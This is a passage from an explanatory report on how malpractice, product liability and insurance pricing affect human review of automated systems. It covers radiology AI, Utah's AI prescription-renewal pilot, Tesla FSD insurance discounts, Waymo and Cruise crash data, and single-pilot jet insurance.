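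The radiologist who read twice also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and the design does not separate the effects of the two. Forming an opinion first may have been enough to impress participants. If so, a hospital could get most of the legal benefit by recording a quick first impression, which would cost much less than a second full reading. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests another explanation, that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. This fits the case badly, because the radiologist who read once had rejected the machine's finding.

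An unaided first reading might also prevent mistakes. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that an incorrect AI result can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. But a second reading takes time, and Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* notes that efficiency is one of the main benefits people expect from AI in the clinic. The pressure to save time therefore discourages the procedure that jurors preferred.

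### What the invented cases leave out

In both experiments, the radiologist had missed something serious. Participants never judged a radiologist who had accepted a false alarm and caused harm through unnecessary treatment. AJMC notes that the follow-up also did not test whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality too.

2 Minute Medicine (2025) adds that participants received fewer details than real jurors would. They answered one question about the duty of care. A real jury hears experts from both sides, deliberates, and decides whether the mistake caused the injury and how much to award. The patient's expert might also dispute the error rates that helped the defense.

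Most importantly, every version in both experiments included a radiologist. The results can help a hospital decide how its radiologists should work, but they do not show whether a jury would be more lenient if the hospital had let the software read alone. A jury might be harsher if nobody had looked at the scan.

A shift in jurors' opinions would affect insurance premiums only after it had changed verdicts and settlements and shown up in several years of claims.

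The Doctors Company, which insures American doctors against malpractice claims, suggests in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow* that AI could help plan examinations and reduce unnecessary scans, and warns that some consequences are not yet clear. The guidance contains no policy terms, so it includes no discount for doctors who follow AI and no coverage exclusion for those who overrule it.

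### From malpractice to product liability

A malpractice claim requires a professional whose conduct a court can compare with the standard of care. If software reads a scan that no doctor looks at, no professional has made a judgment about that patient. The patient could still accuse the hospital of choosing or monitoring the software carelessly, but a claim about the misreading itself would tend to become a product liability claim against the software's maker.

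*The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, described courts as reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable. As long as a clinician makes the final decision, a court can blame the clinician instead.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes the claim against the maker easier. It treats software as a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026.

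Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed tumor would not prove a defect by itself, because every diagnostic system misses some disease. A court would have to decide how many misses are too many. For a patient, proving negligence by a doctor who plainly ignored a symptom might be easier than proving a defect in software that made one of its expected errors.

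Under the directive, the maker's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake, and the maker cannot limit that liability by contract. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the other person at fault. Removing the doctor can therefore help the hospital, which is no longer liable for a negligent reading, but it leaves the maker with nobody to share the cost. This gives makers a reason to sell their software as an aid to doctors, much as Crootof and colleagues predicted.

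The hospital may also gain less than it expects. If it faces expected malpractice losses of $4 per scan, and the maker takes over those losses but raises its price by $4 per scan, the hospital saves nothing on liability. It saves only if the software causes less harm than the doctor did, if patients find it harder to win against the maker, or if the maker underestimates the risk.

### Retinal screening: the maker takes the risk

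Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for this damage and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the photographs. Staff in a primary care clinic can take them. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it carries malpractice insurance for the system.

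Its founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his co-authors Danny Tobey and Danton Char argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that the makers of such systems should be liable for the systems' diagnoses if clinics use them as labeled. Family doctors buy the system to make a judgment they are not trained to make, so they are badly placed to catch its mistakes. In 2019, the American Medical Association similarly called on developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis and to insure themselves against it.

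This arrangement removes an obstacle to working without a human reader, because a clinic would be unlikely to buy an autonomous system if it were liable for every diagnosis. It does not show that insurance led clinics to remove an existing reviewer. Many patients with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and without the software they might not be screened.

Specialists still see the patients whom the system flags. In the trial behind the authorization, it identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease. The other 13% or so would go home with a reassuring result and instructions to return in a year. If the system consistently missed one form of the disease, patients with that form would be the least likely to see someone who could notice the error.

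### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions, and doctors' review of its decisions is due to decrease on a schedule. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend some regulations so that companies can test AI. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers chatbot medical advice and video visits with doctors. The state announced the pilot in January 2026. It lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and covers about 190 drugs for long-term use, excluding controlled substances. The AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

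The signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Review each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Review each renewal afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Review a monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

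Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that the first threshold was 250 renewals for each drug category, which would mean more review than the agreement requires.

Auditing thus replaces human approval. The early phases can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious error among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in 100,000. An insurer pricing the third phase would face the same uncertainty.

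Doctronic cites a 99.2% match with doctors' treatment plans, but that figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals. The State of Utah reports in slides on the pilot that reviewing clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and that the system tends to be too cautious.

The review that the AI would replace is not always careful either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) observes that clinicians often work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at each patient's recent tests. Replacing such nominal review would lose less than "removing the doctor" suggests.

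#### Who pays for a wrong renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue. It also requires Doctronic to protect the state from any resulting claims, but does not require it to carry malpractice insurance.

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor who relies on the AI and only serves as the named prescriber, as long as the doctor does not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider. A doctor who called a patient to check a worrying answer would apparently lose this protection and come under the usual professional rules. This term most clearly favors keeping a doctor in name only, although it concerns professional discipline, not damages.

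Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that the policy was meant to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. Insurance cannot do that by itself, because a liability policy pays only what the insured legally owes. When the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May 2026, it found that the company claimed it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If courts had enforced these terms, the insurer would have had little to pay.

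The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The state's slides later listed changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now describe the renewals as "physician-authorized". They also require private arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, unless the user opts out.

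Whether the insurance policy favors dropping the doctor depends on what it costs in each phase, but the public descriptions don't give its price, limit or exclusions. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs. Courts have not decided this because almost no one has brought a case that raises it.

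#### What is driving the change

Doctronic justifies its proposal by citing the shortage of doctors, not insurance. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least some areas, and refills take up time that doctors could spend with patients. The company would also save money by not having a doctor approve each renewal. These reasons would be enough to explain the phases even if the premium never changed.

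Human review has also protected the pilot politically so far. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state won't be able to make that argument once the first phase ends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still checking every order in July, but that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

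Utah has since extended the experiment to other companies, including Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Legion's agreement also begins with a doctor reviewing 250 requests, and it leaves patients' legal remedies in place.

#### A rare error in the third phase

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But doctors were still approving every renewal, so this is weak evidence of how the system would perform without them.

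Suppose that in the third phase the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and overlooks a dangerous drug interaction in one of every 1,000, or 10 a month. A 5% sample would include none of these errors in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would include none in about 35%. Even when a sample included one, the doctor would have to recognize it as part of a pattern.

Pharmacists might catch some of these errors sooner, because the agreement requires Doctronic to label AI renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a doctor. For riskier drugs, the state has proposed doctor visits at set intervals, and it has removed one drug from the list. These measures focus human attention where a mistake would do the most harm, and they cost less than having a doctor approve every renewal.

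If an error got through, it could injure many patients before anyone corrected it. Doctors who made separate mistakes would each have their own insurance, but here all the claims would be against one company, and anything above its policy limit could be paid only from the company's own money. The bar on class actions would make small claims hardly worth bringing, so the insurer's records might understate the harm to patients.

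## Cars: cheaper cover when software drives, and robotaxis with no driver

Unlike Doctronic's malpractice policy, some car insurance has a published price for letting software drive. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began charging some Tesla owners about half its usual per-mile rate when Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is on.

FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but despite its name it needs a driver who stays attentive and ready to take control at all times, according to EVMagz. That makes it Level 2 on the engineering scale of driving automation. At Level 4, as the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) defines it, the system does all the driving within a limited service area and the occupants are only passengers. The robotaxis of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, are at Level 4.

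### How the discount works

With the owner's permission, Lemonade connects to the car through Tesla's data service and counts the miles FSD drives separately from those the owner drives. Its pricing also considers the software version and the precision of the car's sensors. Lemonade has promised to lower its prices further as FSD becomes safer.

To justify charging half, Lemonade cites Tesla's figures on its website: 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 63% fewer off the highway and 14% fewer on it. In *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, Recamara (2026) says the discount rests on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's own data.

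Lemonade's discount is the same on every road, although Tesla's crash figures differ greatly between highways and other roads. If a manual mile costs six cents, an FSD mile priced on those figures would cost about 5.2 cents on the highway and 2.2 cents elsewhere. Lemonade charges about three cents for both. An owner who uses FSD only on highways therefore gets a larger discount than the crash figures support. Owners also choose when to engage the software, and they may do so when driving is easy.

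For human oversight, the main problem with these figures is that they come from cars with a driver who could take over. When a driver takes the wheel and prevents a collision, FSD's record improves. The figures therefore measure the software and the driver together, so an insurer could not use them to price the same software with nobody watching.

Lemonade launched its FSD discount in Arizona on January 26 and planned to add Oregon a month later. According to BASENOR's *Lemonade's 50% FSD Insurance Discount Reaches Tennessee*, the discount launched in Indiana and Colorado in June and in Tennessee on August 3. Lemonade (2026) announced the Missouri launch on September 2, and in October the company extended the cover to Teslas with an older generation of hardware. EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance* describes the discount as, in effect, a bet that miles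 driven with FSD lead to fewer or less severe claims.

### A month's bill

A pay-per-mile policy has a fixed monthly charge and a per-mile charge. The example in Lemonade's *Pay Per Mile Car Insurance, Explained* uses $29 a month plus six cents a mile, and puts the average American's driving at about 1,200 miles a month. Suppose the discount is exactly 50%, applies only to the per-mile charge, and is the owner's only discount.

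| Miles driven by FSD | Fixed charge | Manual miles | FSD miles | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $29 | $72 | $0 | $101 | none |
| 600 | $29 | $36 | $18 | $83 | 18% |
| 900 | $29 | $18 | $27 | $74 | 27% |
| 1,200 | $29 | $0 | $36 | $65 | 36% |

Teslas cost more to insure than this example suggests. Recamara cites an average of $4,149 a year, or about $346 a month, mainly because repairs are expensive. If the fixed and per-mile charges kept the same proportions, an owner whose car drove 900 of 1,200 miles on FSD would save about $92 a month. The owner also pays Tesla for the software, so the insurance saving may offset only part of that cost.

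### What the discount rewards

The discount rewards drivers for letting the software drive, not for giving up supervision, and it gives them almost no reason to hesitate before taking the wheel. At the example prices, an owner who distrusts the software near a school and drives two miles by hand pays six cents more. Lemonade charges by the mile, so an unnecessary takeover costs no more than one that prevents a crash over the same distance.

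The discount also gives drivers little reason to supervise well. Lemonade's website lists eligibility requirements for the car's hardware and software version, but not for the driver's attention. If many owners stopped watching the road, crashes on FSD miles would presumably increase and Lemonade would have to raise its price, but careful drivers would share much of that increase with the careless ones. In Bauer's model, professional firms subsidize one another in the same way when an insurer does not inspect their skills.

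The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising Level 2 systems can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. By paying people to use FSD for more of their driving, Lemonade may therefore weaken the supervision that Tesla's crash figures partly depend on. Nobody has published data from Lemonade's customers that would show whether this is happening.

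### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury divided the blame for a fatal crash in Florida in which the driver had stopped supervising the car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, an older and simpler system than FSD. He dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator. The car ran through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

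In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jurors valued the harm at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish conduct rather than compensate for harm. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant in the trial. Tesla said it would appeal.

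Two thirds of $129 million is about $86 million, far more than the limit of an ordinary driver's policy. A driver who uses the software for nearly every mile may pay a lower premium, but could still face a loss of that size after looking away at the wrong moment.

Having a driver to blame saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation, as the idea of the moral crumple zone predicts. Without a driver, the jury might have assigned all the fault to the company. But the jury still found Tesla partly at fault despite the driver's obvious inattention, and it awarded punitive damages larger than the total compensation. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. A carmaker that expects juries to accept such arguments has reason to make supervision effective, for example by restricting where the system works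 or switching it off when the driver looks away.

Crashes like this will often involve several insurers. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC, 2026) expects collisions between automated and human-driven cars to raise "complicated, difficult, and fact specific liability questions." Liability is simpler in one respect for a robotaxi, because there is no driver in the car to share the blame.

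### Waymo's insurance claims

The best-known evidence on claims against robotaxis is a 2024 study by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports its main result. Over 25.3 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars led to nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims from other people. Property-damage claims were 88% lower, and injury claims 92% lower, than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

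The percentages imply that human drivers would have caused about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. With only two actual injury claims, chance could have noticeably affected the measured reduction. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction in injury claims could be as small as about 71% at 95% confidence, which is still large.

Waymo produced the study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, so the study was not independent of Waymo. In their earlier study of 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage, and Swiss Re supplied claims on private cars from the same zip codes. Swiss Re also had to estimate how far those private cars had traveled, which *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) identifies as a possible source of error. If people drove more miles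 than Swiss Re assumed, their real claim rate was lower and Waymo's advantage smaller than the study found, and the reverse is true if they drove fewer.

Insurance claims are more useful than crash counts for setting premiums, because claims are what a liability insurer pays, but they measure safety less directly. For example, a robotaxi records its surroundings, so its operator may be able to defeat a doubtful claim that a private driver's insurer would have settled.

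### The independent crash study

IIHS published its own comparison of crash rates in July 2026. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers four cities from 2021 to 2024. IIHS paid for the research and Waymo did not take part, but Waymo was the source of its own mileage data. Descriptions of crashes came from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re on a checklist for studies of this kind.

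The crash reports and police records were hard to compare because companies then had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 company reports, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off or were not really crashes, which left 736. They read each description and kept the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 159 crashes, 89 of which involved Waymo. In 64 of those, nobody was in the driver's seat.

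| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

IIHS's press release gives the Austin figure as 4%, but the exact figure hardly matters because it is based on only two crashes. The data fit a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Even in San Francisco, with 25 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

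The overall result is more secure. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the result does not depend on it having driven more in safer cities. Its cars were also 91% less likely per mile to rear-end another vehicle.

Deciding which crashes people would have reported is subjective. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for mentions of police in the company reports. Police were mentioned in 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they had judged not reportable. Their human crash data covered the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the surrounding area's, the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage.

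Injury crashes were 81% less common for Waymo, but almost half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Nobody died in a driverless Waymo crash during the study. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would still have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, Waymo's own later research on more than 220 million miles found 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

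#### Waymo with and without a supervisor

All these comparisons are between software and people driving without it. None compares software alone with software watched by a trained person, which is the comparison that matters most for human review. Another 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened outside driverless operation, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Waymo's supervised cars because the company doesn't publish their mileage.

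The earlier study by Waymo and Swiss Re included more than 35 million test miles with a specialist supervising from the driver's seat, and claims on those miles were also well below the human baseline. But a company keeps a supervisor on board while it tests its newest software and least familiar routes, then removes the supervisor once it is satisfied. A simple comparison of supervised and driverless miles would therefore not show whether the supervisor prevented crashes or caused them.

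The human baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Software that beats this baseline gives a strong reason to replace the average driver, but a weaker reason to remove an alert professional who has the software's help.

### How much an insurer can learn from one city

To turn such records into a price, an insurer has to decide how far to trust them. Jang applies to Waymo a standard formula for the credibility weight, *Z*, the share of the estimate that rests on the insured's own record:

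*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is experience, measured in miles driven. *K* is the variation that chance produces within each city's record, divided by the real variation between cities. *K* is large when a city's crash rate varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and the insurer should then rely more on the average of all cities. If the cities clearly differ, *K* is small and each city's own record deserves more weight.

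Jang used 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles.

| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight *Z* | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The average for all four cities was 5.59. Austin's estimate combines its own record of 10.15, weighted at 0.115, with the four-city average, weighted at 0.885, which gives about 6.12. Austin's record was 82% worse than average, but its estimate is only 9% above average. Phoenix's record was 48% better than average, and its estimate is 22% below average.

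These weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. A city would need 56 million miles before its own record counted for half of the estimate, and 224 million before it counted for 80%. If an operator removed its supervisors in one city and its crash rate fell to 30% below the average, the insurer would lower its estimate by about 14% using Phoenix's weight, or about 3% using Austin's. The insurer would be just as slow to raise the premium if removing the supervisors had made the cars more dangerous.

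Jang counted crashes of every severity, regardless of fault, and these were roughly ten times as common as the liability claims in the Swiss Re study. An insurer that used only claims would have far fewer events to learn from, so it would probably give each city's record even less weight. Jang also didn't study how much crashes cost, only how often they happen.

#### New cities and new software

A crash record from Phoenix is less useful in a city with narrower streets, more pedestrians or snow. Jang's model lets an insurer draw more on data from cities with similar roads and traffic, but its forecasts are imprecise. The forecast for Denver, which resembles Austin and Phoenix, ranges from 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles, and the one for Miami ranges from 0.05 to 11.3.

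The middle values of the forecasts, about 1.0 for Denver and 0.7 for Miami, also look too low, since none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. This is probably because Jang's formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version that produced nearly all the data raises the crash rate about sixfold. The width of the ranges is a better guide to the insurer's problem than their middle values.

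Human drivers' habits change slowly, but one software update can change how every car in a fleet drives overnight. This makes the fleet's past record a less reliable guide for insurers. The old record will overstate the risk if the new version is safer, and it won't reflect a new fault, which all the cars would have at once. If an insurer uses only data from the latest release, it has very little to work with, but if it combines all releases, it treats different drivers as one. The public data barely help, because they distinguish only three versions and about 99% of the crashes involve a single version.

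Other companies' records are even less useful. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates cover only operators that publish their mileage. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, but nobody outside the company could calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that the driverless car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of Cruise's crashes and 16% of Waymo's. An insurer would be taking a risk if it priced a new operator's cover from Waymo's record.

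#### Insurers who want more evidence

Many insurers think it is too early to price automated miles separately. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports NAMIC's view that insurers first need credible data on how often losses happen, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Ordinary rates rest on studies linking a driver's past behavior to future accidents (NAMIC, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology and the Insurance Impact*, 2025), but a robotaxi has no driver whose record insurers could use.

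Lemonade is already doing what NAMIC considers premature. It has more detailed data than most insurers, and it can raise its rates if claims turn out worse than expected. It may also accept thin profits or losses for a while to attract Tesla owners. Its discount shows that at least one insurer will charge less when software drives, but it doesn't yet show that the lower price covers the claims.

### Insurance savings and drivers' wages

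Even a large fall in claims saves a robotaxi company much less than not paying a driver. The Swiss Re study implies about 4.0 claims per million miles for human drivers and 0.4 for Waymo. If each claim cost $20,000, Waymo would save about seven cents a mile. A driver who earned $20 an hour and averaged 15 miles an hour in city traffic would cost $1.33 a mile, or 19 times as much. Even if each claim cost $100,000, the saving would be only about 35 cents a mile.

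These amounts are assumptions, but the gap is wide enough that wages alone would explain why companies want robotaxis without drivers. Waymo also removed its drivers before any insurer had a long record to base a discount on. Good claims data may still help it get permits and reassure the public. An operator whose software caused many more claims could lose its insurance.

Private owners are not paid for their time at the wheel, so they let software drive mainly for convenience. Lemonade's discount adds a modest financial benefit.

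Robotaxi companies still use some human oversight. Waymo employs remote staff who answer questions from its cars and can suggest a way around an obstacle, while the software controls the steering and brakes. One employee can help many cars, so this oversight costs much less than a driver in each one. How much it helps in a rare failure depends on whether there are enough staff and whether they have enough time.

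### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, as it would after a minor accident. It dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet, reaching roughly seven miles an hour before it stopped again.

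Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. A person in the driver's seat would probably have known that someone had fallen in front of the car and would have kept it stopped. Remote staff had only seconds to receive the images, understand them and intervene, and the car moved without waiting for them.

Remote staff could have helped if the software had kept the car still until a person had looked at the camera images. Such a rule would cause little disruption, since serious collisions are rare. It would also delay the car after many minor collisions, but an unnecessary delay does far less harm than dragging someone. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

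The crash cost Cruise much more than one injury claim. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide that October. NHTSA also penalized it for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Liability insurance does not normally cover the loss of a business whose permit the state has suspended, so the premium would have reflected only a small part of what Cruise could have saved by having a person check.

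The incomplete report also suggests that the data used to set the premium may be unreliable. A credibility weight assumes that the record is accurate, but much of the record for driverless cars comes from the company that benefits when the record looks good.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road* puts Waymo's share of the city's rideshare market at more than a quarter.

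Waymo said that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that cars sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. On the day of the power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but the outage caused a surge in requests that staff could not answer quickly enough. Cars that might have gone ahead safely stood still while they waited for approval.

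Suppose a company has 800 cars and 40 remote staff, each of whom can answer two requests a minute. If every car asks for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive each minute, and the staff can handle 80. If all 800 cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes. The company has enough staff for ordinary days, when cars need help at different times, but not for an event that affects them all at once.

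Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That would reduce the need for human approval in a situation the company now understands. Waymo could also keep extra staff on call, or let one person approve the same action for many cars after checking conditions in the area. Either option would cost money even on days without an emergency.

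Liability insurance gives the company little reason to pay for that. A stopped robotaxi that blocks a street but injures nobody usually produces no claim, so a night of gridlock might not change the company's claims record. If one of those cars had delayed an ambulance, the harm might have been serious, but the patient's family would have had to prove that the delay caused it.

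## Aircraft: insurers who charge less when there is a second pilot

Insurers of small business jets charge less when a second qualified pilot is on board, even though an autopilot flies most of the trip. This is the opposite of Lemonade's approach, which is to charge less when software drives a Tesla. Regulators certify jets such as the Cessna Citation CJ series and the Embraer Phenom for one pilot, so the owner chooses whether to add a second, and the discount shows that insurers value the extra person.

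Airlines cannot choose whether to have a second pilot. According to EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EU rules require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in jets of any size and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats.

### What an autopilot leaves to the pilots

A basic autopilot holds the heading and altitude that the pilots select, and automatic throttles hold the speed. Guided by a flight management computer, the autopilot can follow a whole route, and it can land at suitably equipped airports. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, list newer systems that make a plane descend if the cabin loses pressure, steer it away from another aircraft, or land a small plane after a passenger presses a button.

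The pilots still choose the route, talk to controllers, avoid storms, work out what a set of warnings means and decide where to land if something goes wrong. In an airline crew, the pilot flying controls the aircraft, usually through the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring handles the radio and checks what the other pilot does. A second pilot therefore checks a person as well as a machine, so the discount is only indirect evidence of what insurers think of human review of automation.

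### The price of flying alone

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), an American membership group, publishes advice from its partner insurance broker. AOPA's *Insuring single-pilot jets with co-pilots* reports a "substantial premium reduction" for a jet with a fully qualified two-pilot crew, but gives no percentage. In return, most policies require both pilots to train every year.

Some owners only want someone aboard who could help if they fell ill, and do not want to pay for that person's simulator training. The broker advises them to buy single-pilot cover at the higher premium and bring any copilot they like, though the insurer does not approve that copilot to fly the aircraft. Unlike Lemonade, which sets no condition for the driver's attention, these insurers ask for evidence that the second person can do the job before they give a discount, much as the underwriter in Bauer's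 model does.

Besides charging more, some insurers offer lower liability limits to pilots who fly alone, or refuse to cover single-pilot aircraft above a certain value (Kingsley, 2018, *Navigating Insurance for Single Pilot Aircraft Operations*). FLYING Magazine's *Insuring the Solo Jet Pilot* describes the availability and cost of insurance as the top concern for anyone planning to fly a jet alone. It adds that insurers worry about wealthy owners who have little experience and are used to being in charge.

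Plane & Pilot's *OMG, Insurance!* (first published in *FLYING* in February 2023) reports that a former surgeon with almost 7,000 flying hours received an insurance quote of nearly $100,000 a year to keep flying his Citation CJ1 alone, three times the previous year's premium. He blamed his age and a general rise in aviation premiums. A copilot would have cost about $1,500 a day, or about $102,000 for the 68 days he had flown the year before.

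If a second pilot had brought the owner's tripled premium back to the previous year's level, about $33,000, he would have saved $67,000 on insurance but spent $102,000 on the copilot's wages. He thought about going back to a smaller piston-engined plane instead.

### The Citation accident studies

Brokers justify the higher price with accident statistics. Kingsley cites an older study by Robert E. Breiling Associates, a Florida firm that analyzes aviation accidents. Per flight hour, Citations had 2.7 times as many accidents with one pilot as with two, and up to 3.7 times as many fatal ones. AOPA's *Turbine Edition* describes the study, which covered 1972 to 2007.

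Breiling compared Citations certified for one pilot with Citations certified for two, rather than flights with one pilot and flights with two, because nobody knew how many of the first group flew with one. Many buyers wanted the single-pilot certificate for its resale value and seldom used it, so the study could understate the danger of flying alone. For example, if half of the first group's hours had two pilots and were as safe as the other group's, the solo hours would need an accident rate 4.4 times the other group's to produce an average of 2.7 times.

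The comparison could also overstate the second pilot's effect, because the two groups probably had different kinds of pilots. Owners often fly the smaller jets themselves, while companies hire professionals for the larger ones. Aviation International News (AIN, 2010) reports a later Breiling analysis of turbine aircraft, which include jets and turboprops, in which non-professional pilots had four times the accident rate of corporate flight departments. That gap is bigger than the one between the two groups of Citations, so the pilots' training and experience might explain all of the Citation gap. The same analysis found 3.4 times as many accidents and 13 times as many fatal accidents in aircraft certified for one pilot as in those that require two, but these groups probably had different kinds of pilots too.

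AIN's *Accident Analysis* (2015) avoids part of this problem by looking only at jet models that one pilot may fly, and counting how many pilots were at the controls. It found 107 accidents from 1977 to 2014, 40 with one pilot and 67 with two. Half of the single-pilot accidents were fatal, compared with 45% of the two-pilot accidents. AIN concluded that a second pilot brings only a slight advantage.

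These are counts, however, and their meaning depends on how much of the flying was solo:

| Share of flight hours with one pilot | Single-pilot accident rate relative to two-pilot rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 37% | About equal |
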